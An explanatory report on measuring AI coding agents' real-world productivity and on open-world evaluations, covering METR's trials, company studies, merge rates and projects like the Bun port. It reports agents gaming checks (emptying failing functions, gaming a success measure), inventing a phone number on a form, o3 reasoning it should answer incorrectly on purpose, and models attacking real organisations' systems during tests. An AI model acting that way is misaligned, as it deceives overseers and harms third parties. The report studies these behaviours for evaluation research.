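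Mondal and Bhardwaj expect their approach to be expensive and suggest simulated users as one way to save money. They acknowledge that a simulation may share the blind spots of the system under test, so they want researchers to calibrate it against data from real use first. The medical trial shows why this calibration is essential, and evidence from the freelance judge suggests that researchers would have to repeat it for each new generation of models.

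## What happens when people use AI in their own work?

Apart from the medical trial, the evaluations so far test AI systems working alone. Someone deciding whether to use one also needs to know how much difference it makes to a person who could do the work without it, and that depends on the person as well as the system.

Suppose an AI agent succeeds on half of its tasks. For each task, a developer spends 15 minutes giving instructions and waiting, then 30 minutes checking the result, and does the work by hand if the agent has failed. A newcomer to the codebase who would need 120 minutes without AI takes 15 + 30 + 0.5 × 120 = 105 minutes on average, a saving of 12.5%. A maintainer who would need only 60 minutes takes 15 + 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 75 minutes on average, which is 25% longer than working alone. The agent saves time only if it succeeds on more than 37.5% of tasks for the newcomer (45/120)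 and more than 75% for the maintainer (45/60).

This difference is hard to measure in real work because nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. Researchers can get around this by randomly choosing which tasks people do with AI, then comparing the average results with and without it.

### How METR's trial worked

METR ran such a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe the procedure:

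1. Each developer listed real issues they wanted to work on in their own project, splitting any that would take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each issue would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool, or none.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, submitted a pull request and made any changes the reviewer wanted.
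5. The developer reported the time spent before and after the review.

One issue concerned a stdlib-js function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it returned single exclamation marks as extra sentences. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip ruled out AI, and the fix took 24 minutes. If AI had been allowed and the fix had still taken 24 minutes, the developer might well have credited AI with saving more than half an hour.

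AI can lead people to write longer code or split a job into more pull requests, so counts of lines or pull requests can rise even if people get no more done. This trial also avoided that problem by fixing the list of tasks before the coin flip, so that AI use couldn't change what counted as a task.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

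Average task time was 34% longer when developers were allowed to use AI, but by chance those tasks were somewhat harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. After correcting for this, Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

### Slower, but convinced they were faster

Before starting, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had shortened them by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

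The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged the contribution of AI. In the recordings, when AI was allowed, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster.

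Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: excessive optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their code, the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable AI output, and the models' lack of undocumented context about the projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They lost more time on issues they knew well, as the maintainer did in the example above.

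The trial is only modest evidence of a slowdown, because it had just 16 developers and its confidence interval almost reaches zero. It also covers only experts working on large, old projects with the models of early 2025. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who had not, who made up more than half of the group. This is evidence against the popular explanation that the developers were slower because they were inexperienced with the tools. The more striking result is the gap of roughly 40 percentage points between the effect developers believed AI had on their speed and the effect METR measured. That gap is a reason to distrust anyone's impression of their own speed, even with newer tools.

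### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong with it. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects supplied over 800 tasks.

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
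|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks the developers probably gained more than these numbers suggest, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement.

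One reason is that some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Another reason is that 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without: "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

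To see how this affects the estimate, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, six would take 90 minutes and four would take 30.

| Tasks submitted | Average time with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 66 minutes | 34% |
| Six ordinary tasks and two of the fast ones | 75 minutes | 25% |
| Six ordinary tasks only | 90 minutes | 10% |

Randomly assigning each submitted task gives a fair comparison for those tasks, but it doesn't fix this because they are no longer typical of the developer's work. Losing enthusiastic developers biases the average in the same direction.

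Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. This makes the comparison less reliable, because if developers abandon the longest of these tasks, working without AI will look faster than it is.

The times were unreliable too, because developers often did something else while an agent worked. If an agent runs for 50 minutes and its user spends 10 minutes instructing it and checking the result, the task could count as 60 minutes of elapsed time or 10 minutes of the user's work.

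*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses METR's published data to gauge how much the missing tasks matter. Overall, tasks took 6% less time with AI. The saving was 12% when the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. TFD estimated a 20% saving by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI helped them about as much as it helped the biggest beneficiaries in the data. TFD chose these assumptions to produce a high figure, so 20% is best read as a rough guess at the effect of selection. The true saving could be higher, since the missing tasks could differ from all of the submitted ones.

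### What company records add

Some companies have randomised people instead of tasks, giving an AI tool to some employees before others. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises the largest such study, in which Cui and colleagues combined three experiments with 4,867 developers. Developers with AI completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more.

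This design is less vulnerable to people withholding tasks, and the sample is hundreds of times larger than METR's first one. But the experiments tested early coding assistants, and the number of completed tasks can rise because people choose smaller ones. If employees ignore the tool they're given, the result also measures the effect of offering it and understates the effect of using it.

For newer agents, most of the company evidence comes from ordinary rollouts, in which employees choose when to start using them. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. They used the output of engineers who never tried the tools to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without them. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with an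 interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. Repeating the calculation with a fake start date in October 2025 correctly showed no effect.

The same engineers also merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on five or more days than in weeks without them. This figure is easier to misread because people may use an agent most when they have a lot of straightforward coding to do. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026) tried to remove this bias by comparing weeks with similar amounts of active coding time. Among 16,223 Microsoft engineers, it still found 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks of heaviest use. But coding time doesn't measure how hard the work is. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in both results because it owns GitHub, which makes Copilot.

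An explicit company target is a severe test of such counts. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the target.

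That doesn't mean AI doubled output, since everyone was under pressure to produce more. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. They estimated that AI raised output 1.46-fold at the level of use reached in April. Two stricter methods put the average effect at only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. They found little sign that developers were splitting up their work to game the target, as the typical pull request had become larger.

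The gain was 44% in codebases started since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, which fits METR's results from mature projects. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that the firm later reversed stayed flat. This is reassuring, but the measure would miss code that works and is hard to maintain.

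### More code than finished software

Extra code may not lead to more finished software if reviewers can't keep up. Chen and Stratton (2026) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using records from 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the number of finished issues and projects didn't rise significantly. The data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers asked for changes more often. The issues didn't get longer either, as measured by a model trained to predict how much time each would take.

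Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found much larger effects among more than 100,000 GitHub developers, but these effects also shrank as work got closer to a finished product. Developers who had moved through all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, they started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. In app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage.

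Each of these numbers could be right. If coding takes up 40% of the time between an idea and a release, making it three times as fast shortens the whole process by only 27%, unless the other steps also speed up. But none of the studies randomised who used AI, and firms or developers that adopt early may differ from others in ways that matching and subtraction don't remove. Total usage is also a harsh standard, because people have limited time for apps, no matter how many good ones appear.

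### How merge rates mislead

Merged pull requests on GitHub are public, so researchers can study them in large numbers. One dataset, AIDev, contains 932,791 pull requests by agents in 116,211 repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026). But the results depend heavily on the sample. *VeeReview* cites a 46% rejection rate for agents' proposed fixes, while *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* found that maintainers merged 87.4% of pull requests in which developers had used an agent without disclosing it, compared with 78.9% of those by humans.

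The second comparison reverses within the same repository, where undisclosed agent work was 4 points less likely to be merged. This overall figure is less favourable than the study's comparisons by type of change, described earlier. The two results can both be true if more of the agents' work goes to lenient projects. Suppose a lenient project merges 95% of human pull requests and 91% of agents', and a strict one merges 65% and 61%. If 90% of the agents' work goes to the lenient project, their overall rate is 88%. If the human work is split evenly, its rate is 80%. The agents' overall rate is then 8 points higher, although their rate is 4 points lower in each project.

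Code can also be merged without anyone else looking at it. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a study in which 61.4% of agent pull requests had no record of human review. *Merged, Not Measured* compared performance fixes by agents and humans in the same repositories and found that someone other than the author had approved 35% of the agents' fixes and 53% of the humans'. Nearly all the approved fixes from both groups were merged. Approval by someone else therefore seems to be a better indicator of acceptable work than a merge.

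Before-and-after comparisons have a similar weakness. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) found that reviews became faster and more permissive after 669 developers adopted agents. The agents may not have caused this, because the same change occurred among 228 developers in projects without them.

### Do better benchmark scores lead to more merged work?

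In June 2026, a US export control directive made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) treated the ban as a natural experiment. Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5, measuring the share of pull requests merged within seven days.

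Access to Fable 5 raised that share by 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also found a change of −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) across five ordinary model upgrades, although the new models had scored 5 to 18 points higher on the benchmark.

This is the most direct test so far of whether a coding benchmark predicts the results of people's own work. An important strength of its design is that the developers didn't choose when to lose the better model. But the merge rate had little room to improve, because before Fable 5's release, the developers who went on to use it were already getting 93% of their pull requests merged within a week. In a sample that Hua examined, authors had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, typically within half an hour of opening them, so a merge in this data mostly shows that the author was satisfied.

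The title overstates the findings, because merge rates don't show whether Fable 5 saved time, wrote better code or handled harder tasks. Hua also counted merged pull requests per week for the upgrades, but the interval, −4.9% to +10.2%, includes gains large enough to be useful. Hua attributes the flat results to developers mostly giving agents tasks the older model could already do. If so, the benchmark could correctly rank the models on hard problems without the difference showing up in merges. Part of the 11-point lead may also be spurious, since OpenAI's audit implied that a fair score on SWE-Bench Pro could not go much above 75%.

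### What people report about their own gains

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked in three different ways how much more value they produced, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

METR explains the difference with an example. In one week, a researcher spends 36 hours on ordinary work at the usual speed and 4 hours using AI to make a small website that would otherwise have taken 120 hours. That is 156 hours of work in 40, or 3.9 times the usual speed. But without AI, the researcher would never have spent three weeks on the website, so the week was probably only slightly more valuable than usual. The same applies to the developer who held back 20-hour tasks from METR's trial. Leaving such tasks out underestimates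 the time saved, but counting all 18 hours saved on one would overstate the benefit if the developer would otherwise have skipped it.

A company survey in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) suggests that such tasks are common. When asked what kind of value the week's tasks had created, 59% of respondents named experiments and learning "that have not yet brought tangible value". A quarter mentioned work they would otherwise have put off or handed to someone else when describing how they used agents.

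Surveys are cheap and can cover current tools and the tasks that people keep out of trials. But METR's respondents were far from a random sample, because only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Respondents also had to imagine how they would have worked without AI, which the developers in the first trial did badly. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

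### Trials from late 2026

Randomised evidence on newer agents is scarce. In October, *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reported a small industrial trial in which developers attempted programming tasks under a time limit. On the first day, they finished 3 of 12 attempts with an agent and 9 of 12 without. In one task, both developers working without AI finished with time to spare, while both with the agent ran out of time. Twelve attempts per group are far too few for a general conclusion, but the result suggests that slowdowns didn't end with the models of early 2025.

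Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a much larger trial outside software engineering. The company gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of free access to Claude Code and followed them and a control group for six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but they hadn't submitted or posted more papers.

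Six months may be too short for a new project to become a paper. The two groups also used AI at fairly similar rates (34% of those with access and 25% of the control group used it to clean data), which would dilute any effect on papers. The trial is still a useful check on simpler comparisons. Researchers who had chosen to adopt coding agents were producing more research than those who hadn't, but giving people agents at random did not reproduce that advantage in papers, so the agents may not have caused it.

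### How much do test scores and productivity really conflict?

The best-known apparent conflict is that models were improving quickly on benchmarks in early 2025, while developers in METR's trial were slower with AI. Task length explains much of this conflict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, measured against people who were new to the code. The trial's tasks took experts about two hours, and newcomers would have needed longer. On METR's curve, the model would fail most tasks of that length, so developers had to check a lot of work they couldn't use.

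Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, adds that an agent may need to be right 95% to 99% of the time before people can accept its work without careful checking. This is a guess that the trial didn't measure, but it would explain how an agent can score fairly well on a test and still save no time. Becker also points out that real tasks depend on each other. If an agent does the first part of a job quickly and a person has to do the second, the person may spend the saved time working out what the agent did.

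Benchmark scores and results from people's own work have since moved in the same direction, though they can't grow at the same rate. For the maintainer in the opening example, even a perfect agent would cut a 60-minute task only to 45 minutes, because explaining the task and checking the result would still take that long. To save more time, the maintainer would have to check less or delegate longer tasks, such as the whole-program rewrites some engineers now give to agents.

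The evidence still conflicts with treating benchmark gains as a forecast of finished work. The company studies are consistent with agents increasing code output by a fifth or more, but the increases in completed projects and releases are much smaller or undetectable, and Hua found no sign that a higher-scoring model led to more merged work. A stronger test would randomly assign developers one of two models with different benchmark scores, then measure their hours and how much of their work other people accept. Developers might object less to that trial because nobody would have to work without AI.

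## How is a trial in a live setting run, and what can it show?

A randomised trial measures an average effect over many tasks. Someone who wants to know whether an agent can do one particular large job at all can give it the job in the real world and study closely what happens. Kapoor and colleagues call this an open-world evaluation. They classify studies along five dimensions, which amount to these questions:

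1. Does the agent deal with live users, services or platforms?
2. Would the task take a person days or weeks, with many steps that depend on each other?
3. Are there few enough tasks for researchers to examine each one closely?
4. Can people step in when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test?
5. Do the conclusions come mainly from reading the agent's logs instead of from a single score?

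A study can qualify without a yes to all five questions. When Anthropic had Claude play the video game Pokémon Red, the environment was closed, but people followed one very long task in detail. Anthropic's search for security flaws in the Firefox browser took place in a real setting, but mainly to fix Firefox. Kapoor and colleagues would count such a project only if someone systematically documented the agent's part in it.

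### Why benchmark scores can be too low

Most of the errors discussed so far make AI systems look better than they are. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can also understate ability, partly because of their budgets. One of the projects described below cost about $20,000. At that price, attempting each task in a 500-task benchmark once would cost $10 million, so designers set much lower limits, and an agent that needs more time or money scores zero on the task. Kirgis and colleagues cite hacking tests in which agents kept improving as evaluators raised the amount of text they could process by several orders of magnitude.

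Agents also fail because of obstacles that have little to do with the task. A website may show a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out) or block a visitor that sends too many requests. In a test with hundreds of tasks, nobody is available to help the agent past these obstacles. Kirgis and colleagues found reports that errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failures in some tests.

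When a website blocks an agent, whether that should count as a failure depends on the claim being tested. A CAPTCHA that stops the agent is a real failure if a company wants it to book travel unattended, but the blocked attempt doesn't show whether the agent could plan and book a trip once websites let it in.

The third reason is that benchmarks usually report average performance, while people preparing for new capabilities also need to know the best an agent can do under favourable conditions. A task that takes a large budget and an expert's help today may soon be routine.

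### Publishing an app on the App Store

For their first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. They were mainly interested in the paperwork, which coding benchmarks leave out. A developer has to set up digital certificates, prepare screenshots and a description, put a privacy policy on a public website, answer questions about legal compliance, and get through a review by Apple. The trial would succeed if the app appeared in the store. The researchers also recorded how often a person had to step in and whether a better agent could have managed without that help.

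The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that can use a web browser and keep working for days. It had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The setup took about eight hours of human work and $50. The researchers then did two dry runs to find faults in it, stopping before submission to avoid filling Apple's queue with test apps.

In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish its privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

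People intervened five times. Four of these interventions were unavoidable: one to restart the scaffold after a crash, and three for steps reserved for a person, such as approving a sign-in or the public release. The avoidable one came when the agent couldn't find the login details for the Apple account it had been using earlier. After a researcher reminded it that it already had them, it found a stored access key and carried on.

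The logs also showed that the agent had made up a phone number for a field in Apple's form, using one reserved for fiction. The researchers had missed this during the run. The agent had asked for help with the login details but not with the phone number. The researchers had told it that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number. The invented number made no difference to the result on the trial's main criterion.

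The whole run cost about $1,000, mostly because the agent used an inefficient method to check whether Apple had replied. Developing and submitting the app cost only $25. The researchers had shortened the interval between checks from 30 minutes to five, and at first the agent was spending $35 an hour, which would have totaled $8,400 over ten days. Without being asked, it handed the checks to helper agents and kept shorter notes, which cut the cost to $3 an hour.

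The app works and Apple approved it, but its sound switch does nothing and the text in one store screenshot is badly formatted. As with merged pull requests, approval doesn't guarantee good work. Apple also raised no substantial objections, so the trial didn't test whether the agent could deal with a rejection, which might well be the hardest part of the process.

### Six recommendations

Kapoor and colleagues draw six recommendations from this trial and earlier ones:

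1. State which ability the trial measures and what a success would show.
2. Let people remove irrelevant obstacles, but record when, why and how they did it. Blaming the scaffold for the crash, for example, was a judgement that readers should be able to question.
3. Analyse the logs and publish them, so that others can check the account and look for things the researchers missed.
4. Monitor the run as it happens, for example with a second agent that raises an alarm. In AI Village, a long-running project in which agents pursue open-ended goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unwanted emails.
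5. Do dry runs first.
6. Report the cost, so that readers can judge whether a bigger budget would have achieved more.

Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every published trial lacked a clear definition of the ability being tested, a record of interventions, public logs or an account of the costs. Following the list doesn't make a trial repeatable, because websites and review procedures change, and a later agent may find the first trial's results online.

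### Two large projects that started with good tests

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, describes a much bigger trial. Over two weeks, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 without internet access wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. It has 100,000 lines of code and cost just under $20,000 to produce. The compiler can build the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, and it passes 99% of the tests in most C compiler test suites.

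Carlini put most of the effort into tests and other feedback for the agents, which wrote the compiler's code. At one point all 16 agents got stuck on the Linux kernel because each met the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini solved this with a script that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files were probably fine. If it didn't, the script could switch some of them back to GCC to narrow down the fault. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

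Few software projects have a finished program to show what the right result would be. Even with this help, the compiler is not a drop-in replacement for GCC. It relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on some processors, and the programs it produces run more slowly than GCC's do with all optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to remove such limitations, but new features kept breaking old ones. Speed is easy to measure, and Carlini had assigned an agent to improve it, so a lack of tests does not fully explain where the agents fell short.

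The second project replaced a program that people already used. Bun runs JavaScript code outside a web browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had occurred in Bun. The translation took 11 days and used computing that would cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Up to about 64 copies of an early version of Claude Fable 5 worked at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections.

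This was only feasible because Bun already had a thorough test suite. Its tests are in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. On one version of Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests, about one for every nine lines of the original code. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, and merged the Rust version once every test passed on every supported platform. No test was skipped or deleted.

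Automatic checking was therefore part of the authentic work, as it is when SymPy tests a pull request. It also matched the real goal much more closely than it does in SWE-bench, because Bun's users wanted the new version to behave like the old one and the tests recorded much of that behaviour in detail.

But even this suite missed some faults. The port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One came from a placeholder that an agent had left in the code, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, and Bun crashed. The agents also sometimes satisfied a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty ones, until Sumner changed the instructions.

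A third project, vinext, started with similar advantages. An engineer at the internet company Cloudflare used Claude to recreate Next.js, a popular toolkit for building websites.

| | C compiler | Bun | vinext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 weeks | 11 days | About 1 week |
| Cost of the models | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 | About $1,100 |
| Help that already existed | Compiler test suites and GCC | Bun's code and test suite | Next.js test suite and parts of another toolkit |
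| Result | Builds Linux but can't fully replace GCC | Passes every test | Covers 94% of Next.js's programming interface |

The costs leave out the years of human work that went into the tests and the original programs. These projects are strong evidence that agents can rebuild a program whose behaviour people have already specified in detail, but much weaker evidence that agents could design a comparable program that nobody had written tests for.

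Use by real people is a further check, because many thousands of people using a program every day will find faults that tests miss, although they are unlikely to notice whether its code will be hard to maintain. According to Sumner, Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the new version of Bun since June 2026, and "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), a software developer, examined a copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number higher than that of any public release, which supports the claim that it runs on the new version.

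### What does one success prove?

One success proves that a result is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often to expect it. Suppose an agent gets an app published in a single attempt. If its true success rate were below 5%, this would happen less than one time in 20. The exact one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is therefore 5%, and any rate from 5% to 100% is consistent with the result at that confidence level.

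More attempts narrow this range slowly. With n successes in n attempts, the lower bound is the value of p for which pⁿ = 0.05:

| Successes without a failure | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |

Showing that the agent is 95% reliable would take 59 runs, all successful, which would cost $59,000 at $1,000 a run. Open-world evaluations are therefore bad at ranking models. If two models each attempt the task once and only one succeeds, luck could easily explain the difference. Large differences can still show up. Carlini gave the compiler project to the whole Claude 4 series, and the earliest models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

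A low success rate matters more for some uses than for others. A company that relies on an agent to release its software can't accept failure 19 times out of 20, but a spammer can. If each attempt costs $25 and one in 20 gets through, an accepted app costs the spammer $500, plus the cost of setup and monitoring the queue. Although Kapoor and colleagues had only one success, they sensibly told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them.

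The 5% bound also assumes that the researchers would have reported a failure. If 20 teams each try something that works 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, and readers may hear only about the successes. Researchers can reduce this problem by announcing a trial before it starts, or at least by reporting every attempt.

It is also hard to tell how much of a success is due to the agent. Sumner created Bun, spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude before it wrote any code, and watched the agents for most of the 11 days. Someone who knew Bun less well might have missed the empty stand-ins. Kapoor and colleagues describe another project, in which Claude Code and Codex each tried to train a small AI model to act as a general-purpose computer. Both failed when working alone and produced solutions that gamed the measure of success, but Claude Code succeeded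 when a person guided it.

Most of these reports also come from people with an interest in the outcome. Carlini and Sumner both work at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The estimates of the human work saved are particularly uncertain. Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers about a year, but also says the team would never have done it by hand. The time saved therefore overstates the value, as it does for the websites in METR's survey.

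Publishing the code helps because outsiders can then test the claims instead of relying only on Anthropic's description. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software, reviewed Carlini's compiler and was generally impressed. But the first problem reported on the project's public page was that "Hello world", the traditional first program for beginners, did not compile.

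### When the agent fails

A failure can be just as hard to interpret, because the agent might have succeeded with a better scaffold, more money or another attempt. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried to address this problem in the group's second trial. They took the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded each agent's write-up as if it were a conference submission.

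Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. Ordinary peer review would have been less reliable. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, it found that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review.

Both agents handled all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed promising ideas, then abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They finished with hours left and more than half of the model budget unused. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

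Two failures alone would be compatible with a success rate as high as 78%, but the result is more convincing because the logs show similar mistakes in both runs. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, had nearly all the same problems, so the scaffold probably wasn't the main cause.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But some of the evidence doesn't depend on their preferences: the papers exceeded the length limit, and the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that the lead researchers are known for a particular position on whether AI will soon automate AI research, so interested parties can report failures as well as successes. The group plans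 to repeat the trial with newer models and more papers, which is necessary before anyone draws a general conclusion, because this trial covered only two questions.

### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

All evaluations rely on the assumption that a model's behaviour in a test tells us something about its behaviour in use. But models can often tell a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier trained to detect, from a model's internal activity, which of the two a prompt came from. The classifier scored above 0.7 for all six models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

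That doesn't show that the models act on the difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested. If recognition does affect behaviour, it could distort results in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences.

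One check is to compare evaluations with ordinary use by how often the model mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates for the model Beam, except in an evaluation designed to trick it into breaking its rules. Similar rates are only mildly reassuring, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Kapoor and colleagues told their agent about the evaluation because they thought a capable model might detect it anyway. They argue that this awareness matters less for tests of ability, since an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, whatever it believed at the time. This is right about successes, but a model could also fail on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues quote a log in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should "intentionally answer incorrectly" because doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty. The invented phone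 number also suggests that knowing about an evaluation can change how an agent completes a task, even if it succeeds.

### What if a test reaches real systems by accident?

Kapoor and colleagues chose to use a real platform and took precautions. Their agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, they checked its progress daily, and a person had to approve the app's release. Tests that are supposed to be sealed off can be more dangerous, because nobody expects real consequences.

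In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed another company's systems during testing. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A later search found another incident. Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

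Anthropic first said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. After a closer look, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack it. Anthropic suspects that training in simulated environments may make models too quick to assume they are in a simulation. If so, a model can mistake a real setting for a test, which can do more harm than correctly recognising a test.

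To see whether newer models would do the same, Anthropic recreated the most serious incident in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the result implies for real systems, where a direct test would risk repeating the harm.
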